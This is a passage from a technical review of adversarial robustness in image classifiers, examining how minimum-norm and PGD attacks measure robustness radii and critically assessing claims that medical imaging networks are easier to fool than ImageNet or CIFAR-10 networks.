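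*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduces a faster method, which adjusts the budget separately for each image during the attack. *HO-FMN* (2024), which refines the method, describes it as alternating between two steps. The attack starts with no perturbation and an unlimited budget. One step moves the image towards a wrong label within the current budget, and the other lowers the budget as long as the image is misclassified. For example, the first moves might flip the label of an X-ray without changing any pixel by more than 3 grey levels. The attack then lowers the budget to perhaps 2.7 and looks for a wrong label within that, and so on. The smallest change that flipped the label is the estimate of the radius.

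A fixed-budget attack can do the same with a binary search. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255, halve the budget after each success and double it after each failure. Once one budget has failed and another has worked, they repeatedly test the midpoint between the two. Suppose an X-ray has a radius of 0.34/255 and the attack finds a solution whenever one exists. The search then runs as follows, in units of 1/255.

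| Run | Budget | Result | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | success | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | success | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | failure | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | success | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | failure | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.3438 | success | 0.3125 and 0.3438 |

Four more runs narrow the range to between 0.3398 and 0.3418. Ten runs per image therefore reduce the error from that of a coarse grid to about 0.002 grey levels. With a real attack, only the upper end of the range is certain, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works at the lower end.

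Once every image has an estimated radius, the researcher can read off the median, the 99th percentile or any other value. A plot of the remaining accuracy against the budget, called a security evaluation curve, shows them all at once. Cinà and colleagues used such curves to rank 102 implementations of attacks, some of which measure change by other norms than L-infinity. For each image they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found. They then gave each attack an optimality score, which works out as

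optimality = (ε₀ − average change found) / (ε₀ − average smallest known change)

where ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks have broken every image, and any change above ε₀ counts as ε₀. Take two images whose smallest known changes are 1/255 and 3/255, so that ε₀ is 3/255. An attack that finds changes of 2/255 and 3/255 has an average of 2.5/255, compared with the best known average of 2/255. Its optimality is (3 − 2.5) / (3 − 2), or 50%.

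Among the L-infinity attacks, a targeted version of the automatic PGD used in AutoAttack scored highest on both photograph datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10. So a fixed-budget attack with a good search can match attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation. The method described by Pintor made the top five on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

Different versions of the same attack varied widely in quality. On ImageNet, the original code for untargeted automatic PGD scored 39.1% and a version from another software library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues found that the code differed in the loss, which was cross-entropy in the original and the rescaled margin in the other. A third version scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.5% for the original. It started each search from five random points instead of one, which used more of the 2,000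 passes through the network that the test allowed and left fewer for smaller budgets.

No attack reached 100%, so Cinà and colleagues recommend running several and keeping the smallest change that any of them found for each image, which can only tighten the upper bound. None of their top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, but Ma and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both ran PGD with one. It also helps to save the best perturbation of the whole run, because many programs return the last one even when an earlier one was smaller. The rescaled margin that did so well on ImageNet doesn't work with two-class medical networks, so they need a different one, such as the plain CW margin that Gupta and colleagues use in one of their AutoAttack components.

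By these standards, the PGD test on the chest network is modest, but its conclusion is firm, because a better attack might show that the difficulty is well below 0.3/255 but could not show that it is higher.

### Why accuracy and AUC can fall to zero

An untargeted attack can reduce accuracy in a two-class task to 0%, well below the 50% or so expected from tossing a coin for each X-ray, because it uses the correct label to choose its direction. It lowers the score for pneumothorax on X-rays that show a pneumothorax and raises it on X-rays that don't. If the attack succeeds on every image, every answer is wrong. Anyone who knew this could reverse the answers and get an accuracy of 100%, whereas reversing random guesses would still give about 50%.

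Accuracy under attack can fall below chance, so comparing it with chance can be misleading. In the three-class task in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 43.3% at ε = 0.150 and 34.7% at ε = 0.300 (about 76 grey levels). The paper describes the last figure as indistinguishable from random performance, since guessing would give 33.3%. However, 52 of the 150 images still had the correct label, which is a weak result for a white-box attack with such a large budget. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker could do as well without a gradient by turning every image the same uniform grey. The network would then give them all the same label, which would be right for only a third of the images if the classes were equally common.

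The AUC, which reflects how often diseased patients score higher than healthy ones, can fall to zero for a similar reason. Suppose two diseased patients have scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and two healthy ones have 0.4 and 0.2. Both diseased patients score higher than both healthy ones, so the AUC is 100%. If an attack changes the diseased scores to 0.1 and 0.3 and the healthy scores to 0.8 and 0.6, both diseased patients score lower than both healthy ones and the AUC is 0%. An AUC of 50% would mean that the scores ranked the patients no better than chance.

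When every label in a two-class task is wrong, the AUC is 0%, because all the diseased patients score below the cut-off and all the healthy ones score above it. But an AUC of 0% doesn't mean that every label is wrong. With diseased scores of 0.1 and 0.2, healthy scores of 0.3 and 0.4 and a cut-off of 0.5, the AUC is 0%, but the network labels all four patients healthy, which is correct for two of them.

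Ma and colleagues report that the chest network's AUC fell from 61.25% to 0.00% after PGD at 1/255. The figure after the attack, like the accuracies, appears to cover only X-rays that the network had classified correctly. On those X-rays, the AUC before the attack was necessarily 100%, because every diseased patient was above the cut-off and every healthy one was below it. Including the misclassified X-rays would not have prevented an AUC of zero, because they were already on the wrong side of the cut-off.

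## Are medical classifiers easier to attack than classifiers of ordinary photographs?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than ordinary photographs, but they compared budgets from different kinds of attack. Their strong attacks broke medical classifiers at budgets below 1/255, and they put the budget for photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at more than 8/255. ImageNet classifiers with no defence against perturbations also fail on many photographs at changes of one or two grey levels. Later papers on medical imaging repeated Ma and colleagues' conclusion, including the 2023 work of Joel and colleagues on detecting attacks.

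### Where 8/255 and 4/255 come from

The budget of 8/255 is familiar because researchers use it to test defences. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network at 8 grey levels in 2017, and later researchers kept that budget, which lets them compare new defences with old ones. For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on perturbed images, a defence known as adversarial training, and then attacked them with PGD. At their best points in training, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43.2% of test images at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet network misclassified 62.7% at 4/255. When training continued to the end, these error rates rose to 51.4% and 85.5%. These budgets are useful for comparing defences. An undefended network would misclassify nearly every image at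 8/255, so testing it at that budget would reveal little.

Neither budget is an estimate of the smallest change that breaks an undefended network. In Rice and colleagues' ImageNet results, a network trained to resist attacks misclassified 62.7% of images at 4/255, so an undefended network would probably fail below 8/255. This comparison is rough because the 62.7% includes images that the network would have misclassified without any attack.

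### The original comparison

Ma and colleagues describe 8/255 as the perturbation budget that targeted attacks on photographs need, a value they took from a figure in the 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues. Their own attacks on medical images were untargeted.

The figure plots the accuracy of an ImageNet network at budgets from 2 to 128 grey levels, so it has no data at or below one grey level, where the medical networks failed. The attack was also too coarse for that range because it moved pixels by a whole grey level at each step.

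Kurakin and colleagues' targeted attack pushed each photograph towards whichever of 1,000 labels the network rated least likely. Most of the medical networks had only two labels, so an attack had only one wrong label to reach. On Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet network, forcing the least likely label took a change two and a half times as large, on average, as reaching any wrong label, but the larger change was still only about a third of 8/255.

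The number of classes also complicates the comparison. Ma and colleagues argue that networks with more classes are easier to attack. If so, an untargeted attack should be easier on a 1,000-class network than on a two-class one, and a comparison that uses targeted attacks removes this difference.

The medical networks started as a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers could easily have made a direct comparison by running the same attacks on that network before retraining it, but they report no accuracies for it under attack.

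### Undefended networks at one or two grey levels

Carlini and Wagner's average of 0.004, or about one grey level, limits how many photographs can need a much larger change. For any threshold t,

share of images with a radius above t ≤ average radius / t

If more than half the photographs needed a perturbation of over two grey levels, those photographs alone would push the average above one. So the attack must have been able to fool the classifier on at least about half the photographs at two grey levels, and at least about three quarters at four. Ma and colleagues use the 99th percentile, which depends on the most resistant photographs and can't be worked out from the average.

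The single-step attack FGSM allows a second comparison, at a perturbation budget of 2/255. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey, gives error rates of at least about 63% on ImageNet at that budget and above. If the network would have misclassified 20 to 30% of the photographs without an attack, FGSM reversed roughly half of its correct predictions. With the same attack and budget, Dong and colleagues reversed 42% of correct predictions on their two-class skin network and 72% on their retinal network, which distinguishes several grades of disease. The ImageNet result falls between the two medical ones.

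The table compares estimates of the median robustness radius, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ImageNet estimate comes from the averaging argument above.

| Images | Classes | Experiment | Half reversed at (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Ma and colleagues | below 0.3 |
| Retinal photographs | 2 | Ma and colleagues | below 1 |
| Skin lesions | 2 | Ma and colleagues | below 1 |
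| Retinal photographs | 2 | Dong and colleagues | below 1 |
| Skin lesions | 2 | Dong and colleagues | between 1 and 2 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | Carlini and Wagner | about 2 or less |

The medical and ImageNet ranges overlap, and Dong and colleagues' skin network may even have been harder to attack than the ImageNet network. The chest network could have been easier to attack, but this can't be determined from these figures because an average of one grey level is compatible with a median well below one.

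The two skin networks also differ greatly, although both used images from the same archive. Since two laboratories can get such different results on the same kind of image, comparing one laboratory's medical network with another's photograph network gives only weak evidence about the images.

### Cancer scans, small photographs and handwritten digits

One experiment avoids that problem by attacking both kinds of network in the same way. In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained three networks to recognise cancer in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans, and two more on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The 2022 journal version is titled *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*.

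All five networks used the same pretrained design, VGG16, and were tested against the same attacks. PGD took ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Budget ε | CT | Mammogram | MRI | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.41 | 76.43 | 93.64 | 86.13 | 99.13 |
| 0.001 | 41.84 | 45.36 | 61.36 | 85.29 | 99.06 |
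| 0.002 | 26.92 | 27.68 | 24.32 | 81.93 | 99.05 |
| 0.004 | 25.64 | 23.93 | 6.36 | 71.90 | 99.01 |
| 0.006 | 25.64 | 23.57 | 6.36 | 59.98 | 98.92 |

A perturbation of 0.002, about half a grey level if pixels ran from 0 to 1, was enough for the attack to reverse well over half of the correct predictions on all three kinds of scan. The attack needed more than 0.01 to make the classifier get most CIFAR-10 images wrong, and more than 0.07 for MNIST. By this measure, CIFAR-10 required a perturbation at least five times as large as the scans did.

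*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) repeats the accuracies at 0.004 (25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%) as evidence that cancer-imaging networks are less stable than networks for natural images. These accuracies are easy to misread. The accuracies before and after the attack add up to exactly 100% for MRI (93.64% and 6.36%) and for mammograms at 0.006 (76.43% and 23.57%), and to close to 100% for CT.

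The sums fit an attack that pushed each image away from the label the network had given it, whether or not that label was correct. With two classes, changing a wrong label makes it correct, so if the attack changes every label, the remaining accuracy equals the original error rate. The 2023 results of Joel and colleagues follow the same pattern. On test sets that combined clean images with attacked versions at a perturbation budget of 0.004, their networks had accuracies of 50.58%, 50.18% and 50.00%. An attack that reverses every label gives exactly 50% on such a mixture, whatever the network's accuracy on clean images.

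The 6.4% for MRI was the lowest of the three figures because the MRI network had made the fewest mistakes before the attack, not because it was the most fragile. At smaller budgets, MRI was the hardest to attack. Joel and colleagues also found that, for the most sensitive fifth of the images in each test set, PGD changed the network's label at budgets of up to 0.0003 for CT, 0.00025 for mammograms and 0.0006 for MRI. These budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and equal about 0.08, 0.06 and 0.15 grey levels.

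The contrast with CIFAR-10 remains after this correction. At 0.004, the attack had reversed essentially all the correct predictions on the scans but only about a sixth on CIFAR-10. Even if it had also fixed every mistake the CIFAR-10 network made before the attack, which is very unlikely with ten classes, it would have reversed only a third of the correct predictions.

### Could something other than the medical content explain the gap?

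The number of classes probably doesn't explain why the scan classifiers were easier to attack than the CIFAR-10 classifier. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the scans had two, but Dong and colleagues' three-class skin network was much easier to attack than their two-class one. If that pattern holds here, a two-class CIFAR-10 network would be even harder to attack, and the gap between it and the scan classifiers would grow.

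Clean accuracy doesn't explain the MRI network's greater vulnerability either. The MRI network was more accurate than the CIFAR-10 network before the attack, but it lost all its correct predictions at a perturbation budget where the CIFAR-10 network kept most of its own.

The pixel scale is less clear. Joel and colleagues write that they normalised pixels to unit variance, but also that the attacks kept pixel values between 0 and 1. Both can't be true of the same images, because numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. If the attacks worked on pixels that the researchers had divided by their standard deviation σ, the real change was

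grey levels = 255 × ε × σ

with σ measured on the 0-to-1 scale. The same ε would then mean a larger change for a high-contrast collection than for a low-contrast one. CIFAR-10 has a σ of about 0.25, and no collection can exceed 0.5, so this could account for at most a factor of two. A gap of at least five would shrink to at least two and a half.

Image size could account for much more. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 49 times as many numbers as a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 photograph, so the same ε allows √49 = 7 times as much total change by the L2 norm. A perturbation with ε = 1/255 on the larger image can therefore have the same L2 norm as one with ε = 7/255 on the smaller image. If the scans were that large and the CIFAR-10 photographs kept their original size, this difference alone could produce a fivefold gap.

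Joel and colleagues cropped and resized all their images, but enlarging a thumbnail adds no detail. MNIST is even less like a medical scan. It contains no photographs, and its digits are mostly white strokes on a black background, so a shift of a few grey levels hardly changes them.

Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on the norm. Rice and colleagues tested their defended ImageNet networks with the standard L2 budget of 76/255, or about 0.30, and the best one misclassified 63.0% of images. Shifting every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level, or 1/255, gives an L2 distance of 1.52. That is about five times the L2 budget, although 1/255 is only an eighth of the per-pixel budget of 8/255.

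The amount of training data differed too. Joel and colleagues had 2,600 lung nodules, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions, compared with 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 and 70,000 in MNIST. A network trained on only one or two thousand examples may rely on different patterns from one trained on tens of thousands, whatever the images show.

### What a fair test would hold equal

Neither comparison isolates the effect of medical images.

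| Condition | Ma and colleagues | Joel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | untargeted against targeted | same |
| Network design | ResNet-50 against Inception | same |
| Pretraining | not matched | same |
| Classes | 2 to 4 against 1,000 | 2 against 10 |
| Image detail | similar | scans against small images |
| Clean accuracy | not matched | not matched |
| Pixel scale | unclear | unclear |

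A fair test could retrain copies of one pretrained network on two-class medical tasks and two-class photograph tasks. Each task would have the same number of training images at the same original resolution, and the perturbation budget would always be measured on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Researchers would then use several strong attacks to estimate the robustness radius of each correctly classified image, and compare the medians and 99th percentiles between the medical and photograph tasks.

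The choice of photograph task would affect the answer. Telling two similar breeds of dog apart is a very different problem from telling dogs from aeroplanes, and a medical network might be easier to attack than a network trained on one of these tasks but harder to attack than a network trained on the other. The test would need a range of medical and photograph tasks, with several training runs for each, to show whether the difference between the two groups of networks is larger than the differences within each group.

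Clean accuracy is the hardest condition to match, because many medical tasks are difficult and a photograph network would often be more accurate after the same training. Stopping the photograph network's training early would equalize the accuracies, but it would also change how strongly the network's scores respond to the pixels, which is part of what the test is meant to measure. Choosing harder photograph tasks would be better because the training could then stay the same.

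The claim of an eightfold difference has no sound basis until someone runs such a test at small budgets. Medical classifiers may still be somewhat easier to attack than ImageNet classifiers, and the cancer scans were clearly easier to attack than CIFAR-10 in the one experiment that used the same attacks on both. Konz and Mazurowski compared medical and natural images under better-matched conditions, but they measured how much an attack raises the loss, not the budget needed to change the label.

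## Why can a tiny change to every pixel reverse the output?

A classifier's scores depend on every pixel value in an image, so changes that hardly matter individually can add up to a large effect. An attacker who knows the network can choose whether to raise or lower each value so that every change reduces the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The same arithmetic applies to medical images and ordinary photographs.

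### Adding up the slopes

Let m(x) be the margin on image x, and let gᵢ be the slope of the margin with respect to the i-th number in the image. If each number changes by a small amount δᵢ, the new margin is roughly

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats the slopes as constant over the whole change. As in FGSM, the attacker moves every number by the full ε, here in whichever direction lowers the margin. Every term of the sum then equals −ε|gᵢ|, and the total is

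largest fall in the margin ≈ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

The L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of all the slopes with their minus signs removed. The label changes once the fall is as large as the margin itself, which gives an estimate of the robustness radius:

R ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖₁

With more than two classes, the attacker can work out this ratio for each wrong class and aim for the smallest.

An illustrative example shows how small the radius can be. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 5, which softmax converts to a 99.3% probability for the correct class. The image has 150,528 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average size of a slope is 0.01. Changing a single number from black to white would then move the margin by only about 0.01. But the sizes of the slopes add up to about 1,505, so changing every number by one grey level (1/255) in the worst direction moves the margin by 1,505/255, or about 5.9.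 The margin falls from 5 to −0.9, and the probability of the correct class drops to 29%. The estimated radius is 5/1,505, or about 0.85 grey levels.

### Why random noise does so little

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by ε. About half the changes raise the margin and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift that remains is

ε √(Σᵢ gᵢ²) = ε‖g‖₂

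If every slope in the example has a size of 0.01, this comes to 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. The worst-case shift is √150,528, or about 388, times as large. The table gives both shifts for this example network.

| Change to every number | Worst-case shift | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3/255 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| 1/255 | 5.9 | 0.015 |
| 8/255 | 47 | 0.12 |

Slopes of unequal size make the random shift larger, but only by about a quarter if the slopes follow a bell curve around zero. Random changes would typically have to be about 330 grey levels each to move the margin by 5, which is more than the full range from black to white. A network can therefore classify noisy images almost perfectly and still fail when an attack changes each pixel by one grey level.

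In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a similar rule for changes measured by the L2 norm. If an image has d numbers and the boundary between the classes is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the classifier's output. For the ImageNet networks they tested, √d is about 400. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

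Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions out of d. Their rule predicts that this attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one possible with all d directions, so an attacker limited to 1% of the directions needs one only ten times as large. On two ImageNet networks, the measured average was within 4% of that prediction. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

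Training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 from each pixel. FGSM perturbations of the same size still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise almost never comes close to the worst direction, so the network had hardly any chance to learn to resist perturbations in that direction.

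### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations work because deep networks are too linear. Many researchers had first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered around every image. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can change the score by as much as εmn. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Deep networks consist largely of parts that behave linearly, because engineers choose such parts to make training easier. The most common one, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

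Their evidence was that FGSM, a crude straight-line attack, works. At a budget of ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and it fooled deep networks too. When the researchers moved one image steadily along the FGSM direction, a deep network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, the wrong labels would have appeared only at particular points.

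*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on ResNet-50, the network design that Ma and colleagues used for their medical classifiers. The team attacked an ImageNet version with 150,528 inputs but let PGD change only a random subset of the numbers in each photograph. If slopes add up, an attack that can change a tenth of the numbers has a tenth of the terms in the sum, so it should need ten times the budget. The results for 10,000 photographs followed this rule closely. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success rates against ε times the share of numbers the attack could change, the curves for subsets of different sizes almost coincided. In the illustrative network above, changing about 15,000 randomly chosen numbers by 8.5 grey levels would have the same effect as changing every number by 0.85.

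A linear classifier with many inputs is not necessarily fragile. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives a counterexample with images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images learned weights near zero on the left and near one on the right. The weights add up to about 5,000, more than three times the total in the X-ray-sized example. But a typical image's score is about 2,500 away from the boundary, so the radius is 2,500/5,000, or half the distance from black to white. To change the label, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would make a person unsure of the class too.

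A large sum of slopes therefore makes a network fragile only if the margin is not correspondingly large.

### Does higher resolution make a network more fragile?

In the εmn formula, doubling the number of pixels doubles the damage only if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that the weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Before training, engineers give a network random weights, scaled down when a unit has more inputs so that the signal keeps the same strength from layer to layer. For a single unit with d inputs, a typical weight has a size of 1/√d. The sizes of the d weights add up to d/√d = √d, so the damage grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

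For a unit connected to 150,528 numbers, a typical weight is 1/388, and changing every number by one grey level in the worst direction moves the output by 388/255, or about 1.5. An image of 448 by 448 pixels has four times as many numbers as one of 224 by 224, so the typical weight halves and the shift doubles to about 3. The shift therefore grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for a wide range of deep networks with ReLUs, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof applies only to networks with their initial random weights, and it does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, which have shortcuts between layers.

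They therefore also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew with √d. PGD with a budget of about 0.2 grey levels succeeded more often on the larger images, even though the networks were equally accurate on clean ones. Copying pixels adds no information, so the content of the photographs cannot explain the extra fragility.

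Larger images need not make a network more vulnerable. Any network for the small photographs can be adapted to the enlarged ones by first averaging each block of copied pixels back into one. If an attacker changes every copy by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε, so the combined network has the same robustness radius as the original. Ordinary training did not produce such a network. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the networks on perturbed images, the effect of image size shrank and eventually disappeared, though the networks lost some accuracy. Layers that average neighbouring values also made networks more robust, but by less than the theory predicted.

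Tanay and Griffin object to the dimension argument more generally, because a classifier's score can grow with the number of pixels just as the attacker's effect on it does. They trained linear classifiers on handwritten 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of about 0.16 in both cases, so the higher resolution made no practical difference.

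The two experiments are compatible. Tanay and Griffin strongly regularised their linear classifiers, meaning that training penalised large weights, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that strong enough regularisation removes the effect of image size. Higher resolution gives a network more slopes that can add up, but whether they do depends on the training. Image size may therefore explain part of the gap between cancer scans and CIFAR-10, but not a difference between medical and ImageNet networks that take images of the same size.

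### Where the straight-line estimate fails

A network made of ReLUs is exactly linear only within small regions of the space of possible images, and the slopes change at every border between regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a way to find all the borders along a straight line between two images. They applied it to networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The line from each image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. On average, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. They conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

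Their result rules out the strict version, in which an image and its attacked copy lie in the same linear region. It casts less doubt on the sum of slopes as an estimate, because a gradient can change a great deal without changing that sum much. Suppose that along the path every slope in the illustrative network keeps its original value of ±0.01 but also gains a random part of ±0.025. The gradient has then changed by 250%, but the random parts nearly cancel and shift the margin by only about 0.04, while the original parts still shift it by 5.9. In real networks, the changes in slope may not be random, so only experiments can show how good the estimate is.

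When perturbations are small, the slopes of the loss at the original image seem to predict an attack's effect fairly well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by at most about 1.3 grey levels. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the average size of the loss gradient, regardless of training method. The medical results are mixed. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, FGSM did almost as well as PGD against Ma and colleagues' retinal and chest networks, as one would expect if the slopes hardly changed over that distance. It did much worse than PGD against their skin network, so the slopes at the original image predicted the attack's effect poorly there.

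Taking several steps helps because the attacker can measure the slopes again between steps. Suppose an image has the same slopes as before but a margin of 3. Half the numbers keep their slopes throughout, while the slopes of the other half reverse once those numbers have moved a quarter of a grey level. With a budget of one grey level, the two attacks change the margin as follows.

| | One step | Many small steps |
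|---|---|---|
| Numbers with constant slopes | −2.95 | −2.95 |
| Numbers whose slopes reverse | +1.48 | −0.74 |
| Final margin | 1.52 | −0.69 |

The single step pushes the second half of the numbers well past their best values, which cancels part of its effect, so the label stays the same. When the iterative attack next computes the gradient, its sign has reversed for those numbers, so the attack keeps them near a quarter of a grey level and changes the label.

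The estimate also slightly overstates the attack's effect on images with many completely black or white pixels, such as X-rays with dark borders. Those pixels can change in only one direction, which may not be the direction the attacker needs.

### What a sharp loss surface means

Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a surface above all the possible versions of an image. The surface is sharp around an image if the loss rises steeply within a very small distance in at least one direction. Ma and colleagues attribute the fragility of their medical networks partly to a sharp surface, which they blame on networks with more parameters than the tasks need. (The "sharp minima" in research on training belong to a different surface, which shows how the loss changes with the network's parameters.)

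The loss can look almost flat at an image even when a small change to the image would raise it sharply. In a two-class network, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and its slopes are those of the margin multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. In the illustrative network with a margin of 5, p is 99.3%, so the slopes of the loss are less than a hundredth the size of the margin's. A straight-line estimate made from the loss predicts that the worst change of one grey level will raise the loss by only 0.04. The loss actually rises from 0.007 to about 1.24, because its slopes grow as the margin shrinks. The estimate of the radius therefore has to use the margin rather than the loss.

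The loss can also look flat when plotted along a few random directions around an image, even if a single well-chosen step would make the classifier mislabel that image. In the example, a random change of one grey level shifts the margin by about 0.015 and the loss by about 0.0001.

Conversely, a steeper loss surface doesn't always mean a smaller radius. Multiplying both of the network's scores by ten raises the margin to 50 and makes all its slopes ten times as large. The attack now raises the loss from almost zero to 9, but the label still changes at 0.85 grey levels because the margin and slopes have grown by the same factor. Comparing the steepness of two networks' loss surfaces can therefore be misleading unless their margins are on a similar scale.

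### What makes the slopes large relative to the margin?

The example assumed an average slope of 0.01 and a margin of 5. Attack results give a rough idea of the real ratio of the summed slopes to the margin. PGD at 0.3/255 succeeded on more than 99% of the X-rays that Ma and colleagues' two-class chest network had classified correctly. If the straight-line estimate holds at that distance, the slopes on nearly all those X-rays add up to at least 850 times the margin. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images, they add up to only twice the margin.

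One general reason for a high ratio is that real images vary in only a few of the directions in which pixels could change. Suppose an image has just two numbers, where the first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier that uses only the first number has a radius of 1. A classifier that adds the first number to 100 times the second labels every real image the same way as the first classifier, but an attacker can reverse its output by changing both numbers by 0.01. Tanay and Griffin describe this as a tilted boundary, which lies close to the images but separates them just as well. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation tilted the boundary more, so smaller perturbations succeeded.

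Training doesn't correct the useless weight, because the number it multiplies is 0 in every training image, so the weight has no effect on the loss. It keeps its starting value unless regularisation shrinks it. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2018) extends this idea to deep networks. It argues that a network's output is essentially random away from the narrow set of realistic images, and that with so many unused directions, the boundary is likely to be very close in at least one of them. The argument is informal and has no proofs, but it fits one finding of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. As training went on, the loss gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. Training seems to have flattened the loss mainly around the training images.

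This explanation applies equally to photographs and medical scans. It accounts for how a change of one grey level can reverse an output, but not for why the ratio of slopes to margin would be higher for one dataset or network than for another.

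## What in medical images and their labels makes classifiers fragile?

A tiny perturbation defeats a network when the network's slopes are large compared with its margin, and the training data may influence that ratio. Researchers have suggested that medical images have unusually rich texture, that images with different labels look unusually alike, and that scans contain faint patterns that predict the diagnosis but reverse under a small change. The evidence for these ideas varies widely in strength.

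### Rich texture

Ma and colleagues compared saliency maps of several ImageNet photographs and several medical images. A saliency map uses the gradient of the loss to show which parts of an image affect the network's output most. On some of the medical images, the sensitive area was much larger than on the photographs. Ma and colleagues suggest that rich biological texture sometimes makes the network respond to areas that may be irrelevant to the diagnosis, and that small changes there can alter the output.

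A larger sensitive area makes an attack easier only if it increases the sum of the slopes relative to the margin. Suppose one network has slopes of 0.1 on a tenth of the pixels and zero elsewhere, and another has slopes of 0.01 everywhere. The second network's sensitive area is ten times as large, but the slopes add up to the same total, so with equal margins both networks have the same estimated radius. Ma and colleagues don't report the totals or the margins for the images they mapped. They say texture is only part of the explanation, because photographs can have complex textures too, and they put more weight on the size of the networks.

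Training also affects how far the sensitivity spreads across an image. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, drew saliency maps for two networks on the same CT slice of a right kidney. The normally trained network's map looked almost like noise, while the map of the network trained on perturbed images was concentrated on the anatomy around the kidney. The texture was the same for both networks, so texture alone can't have caused the spread, at least on this slice.

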